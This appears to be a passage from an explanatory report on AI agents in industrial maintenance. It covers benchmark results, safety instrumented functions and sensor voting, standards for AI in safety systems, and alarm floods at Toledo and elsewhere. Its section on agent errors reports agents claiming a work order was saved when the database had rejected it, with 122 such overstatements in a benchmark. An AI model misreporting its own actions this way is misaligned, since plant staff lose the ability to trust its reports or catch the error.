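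Zhou and colleagues describe the system as automating work-order management. Zhou and Patel describe more modest functions. The system retrieves work orders, suggests which ones to combine, forecasts future ones and recommends new ones. They do not list releasing an order to a crew among its functions, and the engineer still has to judge whether the recommended job is needed.

IBM's other system, Condition Insight, gives the language model less freedom. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how conventional software first summarises each machine's past repairs, overdue jobs, unusual readings and plausible failure modes. The language model sees this summary but not the raw readings. It labels the machine "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", and writes an explanation with recommendations.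 Fixed rules assign a label separately, and the developers use disagreements between the two labels to find errors.

Condition Insight only gives advice. O'Donncha and colleagues evaluated it on about 1,500 machines at 14 sites. Practitioners told them that collecting and comparing the records for one machine takes 20 to 30 minutes, while the system takes 15 to 30 seconds. For all 1,500 machines, that would be 500 to 750 hours of work compared with 6 to 13 hours of computing. The saving would be smaller in practice, because engineers would still have to check the results and investigate the many machines labelled "Not Enough Data" themselves.

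The evaluation measured how closely the language model followed its evidence and rules. Language-model judges found that less than 1% of its statements lacked support in the summary. Its labels matched the fixed rules' labels for about 70% of machines with a simple prompt and about 90% when the prompt spelled out the criteria.

Neither figure shows whether the machines were faulty. If a database assigned one pump's sensor to another pump, every statement about the pump could agree with the summary and still be wrong. Engineers overrode some results, mainly because they had local knowledge or knew about planned changes. O'Donncha and colleagues don't report the number of overrides, which would have been useful evidence.

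The assistant built by Löwenmark and colleagues does work closer to a vibration analyst's. One of its agents answers questions about past faults, another compares vibration signals, and a third schedules follow-up work. To simulate daily monitoring, the researchers gave the system old recordings from one machine, a day at a time, and let it decide when to raise an alarm. For each recording, it found the five most similar ones from other machines and retrieved analysts' notes on them. A separate agent then compared the system's report with the analyst's original note. Because the recordings were old, no alarm or recommendation affected a running machine.

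### How much autonomy is documented

*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industrial use of agents is at an early stage and often relies on predefined workflows. It ranks agents on a five-level scale, from tools that assist a person to systems that improve themselves. Condition Insight belongs on the lowest level, where people set the objective and make the final decision. CodeReAct is closer to the second level, where software completes well-defined tasks within set limits.

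No learned model in the systems described here stops a machine by itself. The models work with records and recommendations, while the trip on the mill's pump uses a fixed limit. This fits official guidance against using language models for safety decisions. But these are only a few systems, most of them from IBM, so other plants may give learned models more authority.

A supplier's claim of "autonomous work orders" could mean that the software drafts an order, releases it after approval, or releases it without approval. IBM's published descriptions support only the first meaning. A buyer should ask which user account the agent uses to write to the maintenance system and what that account is allowed to change.

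### Where an agent can go wrong

An error of fact is a false statement about the plant or its records. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru say that agents working from documents can invent equipment numbers and sensor readings or miscount events. If the mill's agent retrieves the standby pump's readings by mistake, it may analyse them perfectly and still report on the wrong machine. These errors are the easiest to check, because someone can compare the statement with the original record.

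In a diagnostic error, the agent draws the wrong conclusion about the machine from correct facts. For example, it might attribute a strange signal to the bearing when a loose cable caused it. An analyst has to check the diagnosis, and sometimes a technician has to open the pump.

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong action. For example, it could find a damaged bearing and recommend an immediate stop when the mill's cost rule favours waiting. The evaluations of AssetOpsBench, CodeReAct and Condition Insight don't compare the cost of following the agent's advice with the cost of the alternatives, so they reveal little about such errors.

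Execution errors happen while the software is carrying out the decision. The agent could attach the order to the wrong pump, create it twice, or report it as saved when the database rejected it. The 122 overstatements in AssetOpsBench show that the last error is a realistic worry. Such errors become more serious once an agent can release orders, because no one reads the draft before the schedule changes.

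### Why a benchmark score isn't a plant's error rate

A score of 65% on AssetOpsBench doesn't mean that 35% of a plant's work orders would be wrong, because many of the tasks ask for information and never lead to a work order. The score also depends on the mix of tasks. Using the knowledge graph, GPT-4o passed 83% of the tasks overall, but only 8 of the 20 in the hardest category, compared with 107 of the other 119. If half of a plant's requests were like the hardest ones, the same software would pass only 65%.

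Results also vary between types of equipment. When Patel and colleagues extended their test, agents completed 26.7% of the tasks on compressor faults in metro trains but over 90% of the tasks from a system already in production. Their success rate on the mill's pump could be closer to either figure.

Small changes to a question can also lower a model's accuracy. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice questions that link failures to sensor readings. It answered 88% of new questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 43% on versions of those questions with changes such as reworded text and reordered options. Larger models may be less sensitive to such changes, but engineers on the job will not phrase questions the way the benchmark does.

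Analysts' notes are an imperfect reference for scoring the software. In Löwenmark and colleagues' data, each note applies to a whole machine, although a fault may show up at only one of its four measuring points. In that case, software that classified all four recordings correctly would agree with the note only 25% of the time. Scores can therefore be low because the labels don't match the signals, and even a high score may show only that the software agrees with the analysts, including when they are wrong.

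Most of these tests also measure success on a single attempt, while a monitoring agent repeats the same job every day. Patel and colleagues argue that industry needs consistent success over repeated trials, but their main results give the success rate for a single trial. Suppose an agent checks the mill's pump daily and is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 97% chance of giving at least one wrong result within a year. Whether that matters depends on which result is wrong and whether anyone catches it.

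The mill can measure the agent's error rate only by comparing the agent's recommendations with what technicians find. The comparison has to include inspections of some pumps that the agent has declared healthy.

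## Automatic shutdown and fail-safe design

The trip on the mill's pump works without a learned model or anyone's approval. Plants have relied on this kind of protection for decades, and engineers can estimate how often it will fail to act and how often it will stop a healthy machine. A company that wants AI to stop machines needs comparable figures for the AI.

### From the sensor to the breaker

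A safety instrumented function is a single protective task, such as stopping a pump before an overheated seal bursts and sprays hot water at people nearby. It needs a sensor, a logic solver and a final element. The sensor measures vibration, temperature or pressure, and the logic solver, usually a dedicated controller, compares the reading with the limit. The final element carries out the shutdown. On the pump it is the breaker that cuts power to the motor, while on a boiler it is more often a valve that shuts off the fuel. If the breaker jams, the pump keeps running even when the sensor works perfectly.

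In a fail-safe design, the failures that engineers expect lead to the safe state. A pump's trip circuit, for example, carries a current as long as everything is normal. If a wire breaks or the supply fails, the current stops, the breaker opens and the pump shuts down. Some failures don't trigger a shutdown and go unnoticed, and engineers call these dangerous undetected failures. A vibration sensor that has worked loose may keep sending a low, normal-looking reading, and nobody will know until a technician tests it or the bearing fails.

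Companies keep the safety system separate from ordinary control because control faults often create the danger. If one controller handled both a pump's speed and its automatic shutdown, a single fault could drive the pump too fast and disable the shutdown. Separation also prevents engineers from accidentally changing a shutdown limit when they adjust production settings.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to safety instrumented systems in the process industry. Under both, a company works out how much each function has to reduce the risk, then designs the function to achieve that. A function that seldom has to act is measured by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it won't work when needed. The standards sort these probabilities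 into safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

If the pump needs an emergency stop once in ten years and the shutdown system has a 0.005 probability of failing when needed, the mill should expect one missed stop in 2,000 years. A low probability of failure isn't enough to qualify the system for a safety integrity level. The standards also set requirements for how engineers design and check the system, because a programming mistake is present in every copy of the software from the first day.

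API 670, a standard from the American Petroleum Institute, covers the instruments that protect large turbines, compressors and pumps against excessive shaft vibration, shaft movement, bearing temperature and speed. For overspeed, it specifies three measuring circuits and a shutdown when two of them detect the fault. Engineers choose the limits for each machine, and a technician can test the shutdown by feeding in a known signal. Condition-monitoring software often reads a copy of the same signals, so a faulty sensor can send bad data to both the software and the shutdown system.

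### Voting among sensors

Suppose a vibration sensor has a dangerous undetected failure rate of 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years, and a technician tests it every year. A failure can happen at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half a year. The probability of failure on demand is then 0.02 × ½ = 0.01.

With two sensors, the mill can let either one trip the pump, which engineers call one-out-of-two voting. The protection fails only if both sensors have failed. The probability of this is about (0.02t)² at t years after the test, and its average over the year is 0.02² / 3, or 0.00013. In two-out-of-three voting, the pump stops when any two of three sensors signal a trip. The failure of any of the three pairs of sensors would defeat the trip, so the average probability is three times as high, at 0.0004.

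These calculations assume that sensors fail independently. In practice, a technician may miscalibrate all of them on the same afternoon, or water may get into a shared junction box. Suppose 10% of failures have a common cause and disable every sensor at once. These failures can be treated as those of a single sensor with a failure rate of 0.002 a year, and they add 0.001 to the probability of failure however many sensors there are.

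Sensors can also fail by signaling a stop when nothing is wrong. The last column of the table assumes that each sensor does this 0.05 times a year, that 10% of these failures also have a common cause, and that technicians repair a faulty sensor within three days.

| Voting | Failure on demand, independent sensors | Failure on demand, 10% common cause | Spurious trips a year, 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
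| One out of one | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 0.095 |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.005 |

Common-cause failures make the pair of sensors about eight times more likely to miss a trip and move both voting arrangements from the level 3 range to level 2. They also remove most of the pair's advantage over two-out-of-three voting. The pair stops a healthy pump about once in ten years, compared with once in 200 years for two-out-of-three voting. If a pump is expensive to stop, it is reasonable to accept a slightly higher chance of a missed trip in exchange for fewer false stops. A fourth sensor would hardly help, but testing every six months would cut the chance of a missed trip with two-out-of-three voting from 0.0013 to about 0.0006.

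Common causes of failure are easy to overlook on a drawing. A 1988 event report held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a circuit at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in which 12 instruments, including four controllers for the condensate and feedwater system, shared one fuse. When the fuse failed, the pumps that supply water to the reactor tripped.

The breaker and the logic solver can also fail. If they add 0.005 and 0.0001 respectively, the probability that the whole function fails with two-out-of-three voting is 0.0064. Perfect sensing would reduce that only to 0.0051, so a more sophisticated detector adds little safety where the breaker is the weak part. It could add more if the fixed limit is the wrong test for some fault, because the calculation covers only whether the sensors work.

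The same reasoning applies to a vote among AI models. Suppose three models each miss 2% of dangerous faults, and the pump stops only if at least two detect a fault. If their misses were independent, the system would miss only 0.12% of faults. If half of each model's misses are shared by all three, it misses about 1%, roughly half the rate of a single model.

Models often share sources of error. If they read the same accelerometer and it comes loose, they all receive the same wrong signal. Models trained on the same records also lack examples of the same faults. Three networks trained only on engines with compressor faults, like those in Lawal and colleagues' test, could all misjudge a failing fan.

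The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It recommends combining redundancy with diversity, such as separate development teams, different training data and labelling rules, and different kinds of sensor. For the pump, a temperature sensor and a conventional limit would be a more independent check on a vibration model than a second vibration model.

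### Hatch and Sayano-Shushenskaya

Two well-documented events, neither of which involved AI, show a trip without a hazard and a hazard without a trip.

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 at the Hatch nuclear plant shut down automatically after an engineer updated a computer on the plant's business network. In *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, Krebs (2008) reported from a filing with the NRC that the computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and that the update was meant to synchronise data between the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system, and the safety systems treated the missing data as a fall in the cooling-water level. The shutdown lasted 48 hours.

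The plant's operating company told Krebs that the emergency systems had worked as designed and that the plant was never in danger. That is a fair account of the trip itself, because treating missing data as a possible emergency was cautious. The weak point was the link that let a monitoring computer change control data. Technicians already knew about the two-way connection but had not yet fixed it, and the engineer who installed the update did not know that a restart would affect the control system. Afterwards, the plant physically removed the network connections between the affected servers. A maintenance agent with write access could recreate that path from monitoring to control.

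Unit 2, a turbine at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Siberia, kept running despite severe vibration until it broke loose on 17 August 2009. Water flooded the powerhouse, killing 75 people. According to the Investigative Committee of Russia, the country's criminal investigation agency, the vibration of a turbine bearing had reached 840 microns, more than five times the permitted 160. A certificate issued after repairs earlier that year had rated the vibration "satisfactory". The investigators alleged that monitoring staff had deliberately rated the unit too highly, and that their manager ignored the vibration as it grew.

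The cause is less certain than these figures suggest. The regulator's preliminary report tentatively blamed vibration-related metal fatigue in the studs holding down the turbine cover. IAHR (2020), an association of hydraulic engineers, points out that the report did not explain the large upward force needed to cause the damage, and that the regulator withdrew it a few months later. Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes* adds that the technical investigation named additional variable loads as the main reason without establishing where they came from.

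It is therefore unclear whether stopping the turbine at 160 microns would have prevented the accident. Running it far above its limit was still indefensible. A better forecast would not have changed much, because the measurement had already crossed the limit and someone had to act on it. Claims Journal's *Negligence a Factor in Russian Power Plant Accident That Killed 75* (2009) reports that the regulator's director called negligence a major factor. Blame also extended well beyond the monitoring staff. According to the trade magazine POWER, the regulator's report named six officials, including the former head of the national power company.

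There was also pressure to keep the turbine running. After a fire at the Bratskaya plant the day before, the grid dispatcher moved that plant's load to Sayano-Shushenskaya. NS Energy, another trade publication, reports that output there swung between 2,800 and 4,400 megawatts overnight, with Unit 2 taking the largest swings. Stopping Unit 2 would have removed a machine the grid was using to balance supply.

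### When stopping does harm

Stopping a pump that cools a hot process is unsafe while the process is still hot. If the pump's bearing has a 2% chance of failing in the next hour and there is no standby pump, tripping the pump turns a 2% risk of losing the cooling into a certainty. It is better to shut down the process first and stop the pump once the process has cooled.

Nuclear reactors are the clearest example of equipment that shutdown alone doesn't make safe, because their fuel keeps producing heat. NRC inspectors reported that in March 1994 a blown fuse interrupted the cooling of Hatch Unit 2 about 30 hours after operators had shut the reactor down. A shutdown can also cause a new problem. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 24, 2019* (2019) describes a plant whose electrical supply failed to switch to its alternative source after a turbine trip. The plant lost its normal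 feedwater, and back-up systems had to maintain the water level and remove the heat.

Whether a ventilation fan should shut down automatically depends on the situation. Stopping a vibrating tunnel fan on an ordinary night reduces air quality somewhat, but stopping it during a fire can fill the escape route with smoke, so a designer may reasonably let it run until it breaks. Stopping an aircraft engine during take-off is also unsafe, because a twin-engine aircraft would lose half its thrust. The crew may need a damaged engine for another few minutes, so a maintenance system should warn them and leave the shutdown to them or to the engine's certified protection.

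Tripping a power station on a cold winter evening can endanger people far from the turbine. If other generators cannot take up the load, homes lose electric heating. If the grid operator can arrange a replacement within an hour and the turbine can last that long, a delayed stop is safer than an immediate one. Vibration readings contain no information about the grid, so the trip logic can't account for these conditions unless engineers design it to.

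Derating is often gentler than a shutdown but can still lead to one. At Hatch, an automatic reduction in generator load led to a reactor shutdown, according to the full title of Southern Nuclear's *Main Generator Runback Due to High Stator Water Cooling Water Temperature Results* (2009). Engineers therefore need to define the safe state for each operating condition, and the steps to reach it, before any system gets authority to stop or slow a machine. If the mill has a standby pump available, the sequence could be to start it, confirm that water is flowing, and only then stop the damaged pump.

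### What the standards say about learned models

According to TR 5469, mature safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report classifies AI by its use and by how well engineers can verify it.

Usage level A1 covers AI that can make automated decisions inside a safety system, such as a model that decides when to trip the pump. Level A2 covers AI that is inside the safety system but makes no such decisions, such as a model that only diagnoses faults. Level B covers AI that engineers use while developing the system. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that is separated enough from the safety function to have no effect on it.

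The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. An agent that defers maintenance would qualify even if it has no connection to the trip circuit. Suppose its deferrals mean that the pump needs an emergency stop every two years instead of every ten. If the trip has a failure probability of 0.0064 each time it is needed, the expected time between missed trips falls from about 1,560 years to about 310. People beside the pump then face five times the risk, even though the trip is as reliable as before.

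TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to show that it reduces risk enough, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III. The report assumes that learning happens offline, during development, at every usage level except D. A model that keeps learning in the plant gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

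A model that decides when to trip a machine is very hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous faults, engineers need to test it on about 3,000 such faults without a single miss. A company with 100 similar pumps, each needing an emergency stop once in ten years, would need about 300 years to collect those cases. Simulations and recordings of old faults can shorten the wait, but the result is valid only if the test cases resemble what the plant will encounter.

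For this reason, TR 5469 prefers a system that tolerates AI failures to one that depends on improving the model alone. One option is a limiter, a conventional function that confines the model to a safe range. At the mill, engineers could let a model lower the pump's vibration limit when it detects a fault but never raise it above the value they set. The report warns that the range can be so tight that the AI only reproduces the limiter's behaviour, in which case the mill could use the limiter alone.

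TR 5469 is informative guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko Digital. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. The first part has the same scope as TR 5469. The German standards body DIN's page for it, *Artificial intelligence*, lists AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

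The IEC is also revising the part of IEC 61508 that covers hardware and whole systems. The new edition introduces requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions, both of which matter if a model checks the sensors. Until these documents are final, a supplier that wants to put a learned model in a safety function has to build much of the safety argument itself.

### Adviser, stop request or safety function

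As an adviser, the AI tells the operator that the bearing is deteriorating and leaves the trip system alone. Its false alarms distract the operator somewhat but don't stop production, and the operator can allow for circumstances such as a standby pump being out for repair. But nothing happens if nobody responds. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, people kept running a machine that was already far over its limit, which shows the danger of relying on advice alone. An adviser is also too slow for a fault that develops in seconds.

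A stronger arrangement lets the AI request a stop through the ordinary control system, which checks that a stop is safe and then carries it out in the right order. The AI cannot block a trip, raise a limit or restart the pump. If the AI misses a fault, the conventional trip is still there, so the mill is no worse protected than before.

This arrangement increases the number of needless stops. Suppose a model checks the pump every hour and wrongly requests a stop once in 10,000 checks. That would cause about 0.9 false stops a year and, at 40,000 dollars a stop, roughly 35,000 dollars of lost production. Two-out-of-three voting among conventional sensors gave 0.005 false stops a year. Requiring several bad readings in a row would help with random errors, but not with a persistent fault such as a loose cable.

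After two good years, a manager may become complacent and decide to test the conventional trip less often because the AI usually acts first. The mill then depends on the AI for safety, although nobody has assessed it for that job. The mill should calculate the risk as if the AI did not exist, and keep to the test intervals that result.

Putting the model inside the safety function makes sense only if it can do something a conventional instrument can't. Recognising a person in a camera image is one example, because no single threshold separates a person from a shadow. Speed is a weaker argument, because a conventional relay is fast enough for most jobs where people are physically too slow. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* accepts full automation for these jobs, such as preventing cascading electrical failures, but only within predefined safety constraints and with a fallback.

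The case for putting a model inside the safety function is weak for bearing faults. Vibration and temperature limits already exist, technicians can test them, and the evidence for learned models is weaker under unfamiliar conditions. Letting the AI request a stop is the better choice for the mill's pump, if the standby can take over and a trial without control authority has shown few false requests. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as with the tunnel fan, the AI should remain an adviser.

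### When the AI or its data fails

A plant that uses AI in any of these roles needs a fallback mode, a defined way of running the machine without the AI. CISA advises companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. For maintenance, the natural fallback is the fixed inspection schedule and conventional limits that the plant used before.

| Failure | How the mill detects it | Fallback |
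|---|---|---|
| One sensor fails | Flat or impossible signal, or disagreement with the others | Count the sensor as a vote to stop, and repair it within three days |
| Data stop arriving | No new reading for ten minutes | Keep the conventional trip, and send a technician with a handheld meter |
| Conditions differ from the training data | Load, speed or paper grade outside the tested range | Ignore the model's forecasts, and return to four-weekly checks |
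| The model or its server is down | A missed signal that it should send every minute | Cancel its open deferrals, and restore the original due dates |

Missing data should never count as a healthy reading, but the right response depends on what the data are used for. The protective system may need to stop the pump when it loses its signal. If only the forecasting software loses its feed and the pump's trip still works, that loss is no reason to stop the pump. At Hatch, a fault on the monitoring side reached the protective side, and the plant lost two days of output.

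The mill also can't rely on the model to signal its own failures. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. The checks in the table therefore use simple facts, such as the age of the last reading. TR 5469 also calls for detection early enough for the system to reach a safe state. A heavy turbine may need many minutes to run down, so it is too late to discover a bad model when the turbine should already be stopping.

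The simplest fallback in TR 5469 is cutting the power, which suits a paper-mill pump with a standby but not a pump that cools a reactor. For a machine that must keep running, the fallback may be a conventional controller that operates it at reduced load while people take over the monitoring.

Going back to a fixed schedule takes technicians, and a plant may employ fewer of them because of the AI. Say the mill has 200 pumps that, without the AI, need a manual check every four weeks, or 50 checks a week. With the AI in service, the mill checks each pump every 13 weeks and keeps enough technicians for about 15 checks a week. If the AI fails, about 138 pumps are overdue on the first day, and the crew can do less than a third of the 50 checks needed each week. The mill has to keep more technicians than the AI schedule requires, or arrange for contractors, and decide in advance which pumps to check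 first.

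## False alarms, missed alarms and alarm fatigue

An advisory AI protects the mill's pump only if someone acts on its alarms. People who have checked many false alarms tend to respond to the next alarm more slowly or not at all, which engineers call alarm fatigue. A detector that rarely raises an alarm avoids this problem but misses more faults.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 machines, and 10 of them will fail in the next three months. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it raises an alert for 9 of the 10. It also has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it raises an alert for about 50 of the 990 healthy machines. Only 9 of the 59 or so alerts, about 15%, are for machines that will fail.

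It is easy to mistake the 90% for the chance that an alert is real. That chance also depends on the base rate, the proportion of machines that will fail. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, the share of alerts that are real is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

| Detector | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
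| False-positive rate cut to 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| Original detector, used only on 100 worn machines that include all 10 failures | 9 | 4.5 | 67% |

When failures are rare, cutting the false-positive rate greatly raises the share of alerts that are real, but catching more failures hardly changes it. The last row shows that a company can get the same improvement without a better detector if its engineers know which machines are most at risk and monitor only those, though this leaves the other 900 unmonitored.

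The table assumes one check per machine. If the detector checks every week and the 5% false-alert rate applies to each check, about 455 healthy machines (46%) will have at least one false alert within 12 weeks, compared with 10 machines that will fail. This assumes weekly errors are independent. In practice, the same few machines often cause repeated false alerts, so fewer machines would be affected.

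A company can also reduce false alerts by raising the alarm limit, but the detector will then usually miss more failures. Suppose a higher limit cuts the false-positive rate to 0.5% and the sensitivity to 60%. The detector then gives 6 real alerts and 5 false ones, and misses 4 failures instead of 1. If each inspection costs 2,000 dollars, the 45 fewer false alerts save about 90,000 dollars. The three additional missed failures cost 1.14 million dollars, based on the mill's figure of 380,000 dollars for the extra cost of a failure. The lower limit is therefore the better choice, as long as someone inspects every machine the detector flags.

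### How people respond to unreliable alarms

*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. For each participant, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so people whose alarms were genuine a quarter of the time answered roughly a quarter of them. Most of the others answered all of the alarms or none.

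If the alarms all look alike, matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are real is a poor strategy. It is better to answer every alarm if a missed fault is expensive enough, and otherwise to answer none.

This behaviour can change which of the two detectors is the better choice. If the company's staff check only 15% of the noisy detector's alerts, they will find 1.4 of its 9 real ones on average. If they check 55% of the stricter detector's alerts, which is about the share that are real, they will find 3.3 of its 6. The stricter detector then prevents more than twice as many failures, but a company that compares detectors only by their sensitivity would choose the noisy one.

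Trained staff may handle false alarms better than laboratory participants do. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed nearly 500 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored real alerts or responded to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

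The controllers had a radar picture, so they could judge the danger for themselves. A vibration analyst who can open the raw signal is in a similar position, which may be why the analysts who worked with Löwenmark and colleagues could cope with a system even though they found fewer than 20% of its alarms informative. A planner who receives only a line of text with a machine number has nothing to check the alarm against, and is more likely to behave like the laboratory participants.

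Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed faults reduce reliance because operators who no longer trust the system to catch faults go back to watching the readings themselves. People can also trust a system too much, which is known as automation bias.

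### Keeping the number of alarms manageable

Three documents set most of the expectations for industrial alarms. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). IEC 62682 is the international standard that grew out of it and has essentially the same alarm-rate targets. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, which represents plant owners.

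Under ISA-18.2, about six alarms an hour is acceptable for one operator in steady operation, and about twelve is the most an operator can manage. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reports the limits for a plant in trouble in its investigation *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The ASM Consortium in the table is an industry group that studies how operators handle abnormal situations.

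| Alarms in 10 minutes | Meaning | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | Alarm flood: more than one operator can respond to effectively | ISA-18.2 and others |
| 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with | EEMUA 191 |
| More than 50 | The company should assess the effect of its alarms | ASM Consortium |
| More than 100 | Excessive, and the operator will very likely stop using the system | EEMUA 191 |

ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. CSB points out that 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet this target even if a single operator spent nearly a whole shift in a flood.

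To reduce the number of alarms, engineers start with rationalisation, a review of every alarm to decide whether it is necessary, what its limit should be and how the operator should respond. On the mill's pump, they would remove a "motor running" alarm because nobody has to do anything about it. They give each remaining alarm a priority based on how serious the consequences are and how quickly someone has to act. ISA-18.2 suggests giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority, because operators can't tell which alarm to handle first when the screen is full of red ones.

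Some alarms repeat because a reading hovers around its limit. If a pump's vibration alarm is set at 7 millimetres a second and the reading moves between 6.9 and 7.1, the alarm can sound every few seconds. With a deadband, the alarm clears only after the reading has fallen well below the limit, say to 6.5. With an on-delay, it sounds only after the reading has stayed high for a few seconds. This also delays real alarms, so it suits a slowly failing bearing better than a pump that is running dry.

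Suppression keeps an alarm from reaching the operator even though the alarm condition is present. Engineers can program this in advance, for example by silencing a low-flow alarm whenever the pump is switched off. Such rules depend on the software correctly identifying the machine's state. If the pump trips unexpectedly and the software treats it as deliberately switched off, it will hide an alarm that the operator needs.

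Shelving lets an operator temporarily suppress a nuisance alarm. The system restores the alarm after a set period, and engineers can exempt important alarms from shelving. At the Toledo refinery, the maximum period was 12 hours. This is long for a fault that can develop in minutes, and the alarm may return during someone else's shift.

### Toledo: too many alarms

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, and caused about $597 million in damage. In the 12 hours before the fire, the control room received 3,712 alarms, about one every 12 seconds.

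A leak early that day led the refinery to shut down several units, but the crude oil unit kept running. By early evening, a drum in that unit was overfilling. At 5:41 p.m., an operator in the control room opened a valve to relieve it, which sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, into a tower that was handling only vapour. The tower overflowed through a bypass pipe into another drum, which normally held fuel gas.

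A high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum sounded at 6:10 p.m., and the control room sent workers to drain it. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024) quotes the instruction as "as fast as you guys can". Two of the workers opened the drum and let the liquid run onto the ground, possibly believing it was a solution of amine and water. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m.

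The control room had the information it needed to find the source. In the last 75 minutes, the most frequent alarm was for high flow into the fuel gas drum from the plant that contained the overflowing tower. At one point it sounded 22 times in a minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7:04 p.m., 18 minutes after the fire started. An operator had also shelved the tower's two high-level alarms while the tower was filling.

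These failures happened when operators faced more alarms in one evening than anyone could read. They were not alarm fatigue in the usual sense, because the operators had not spent the year learning to ignore a noisy system. The console averaged about five alarms an hour in January 2022 and nine on the day before the fire, although the rate was higher when the refinery restarted in the summer. On the day of the fire, it averaged 254 an hour, with 24 to 281 every ten minutes during the night shift.

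The CSB concluded that better use of deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. This is only partly convincing, because removing the repeats would not have ended the flood. Six repeating alarms produced 47% of the 765 alarms in the last 75 minutes. If each of those six had sounded only once, about 410 alarms would have remained, or 55 every ten minutes. Even if all 203 separate alarms had sounded only once, the rate would have been 27 every ten minutes, nearly three times the flood threshold. Less repetition would still have made the important alarm easier to see.

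Shutting down the refinery's crude unit or putting it into hot circulation, a holding mode, would have reduced the alarm flood at its source, but nobody ordered either. The investigators thought either step would probably have given the operators enough time to find the open valve. They listed the failure to shut down as a contributing cause, along with the alarm flood and the refinery's reliance on people to prevent overflows.

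An automatic shut-off would have helped more than any change to the alarms. An early design for the plant included an interlock to close the naphtha valve when the tower was too full, but the design team may have deleted it in 2016, before installation. In 2019, naphtha overflowed into the same fuel gas drum, and operators closed the valve before the liquid reached the furnaces. The refinery added no automatic protection afterwards. The overflow had shown that the hazard was real, but the operators' success in stopping it made it easier to keep relying on them.

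The board issued seven recommendations. Four went to the refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company:

- Install automatic protection against overflows.
- Set out when an abnormal situation calls for a shutdown.
- Give employees clear authority to stop unsafe work.
- Judge alarm performance during individual floods as well as by monthly averages.

Two more asked the American Petroleum Institute for guidance on preventing overflows, and one asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods to ISA-18.2.

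In response to the alarm recommendation, the refinery now analyses alarm floods daily and monthly, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. Its process control team also reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The board closed that recommendation as acceptable in December 2024. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) lists the change to ISA-18.2 as still open in May 2025, with an acceptable plan and timetable from ISA.

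### East Palestine: one weak alert

In East Palestine, also in Ohio, the problem was a real alert that looked unimportant. On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials, and a fire forced about 2,100 residents to leave their homes.

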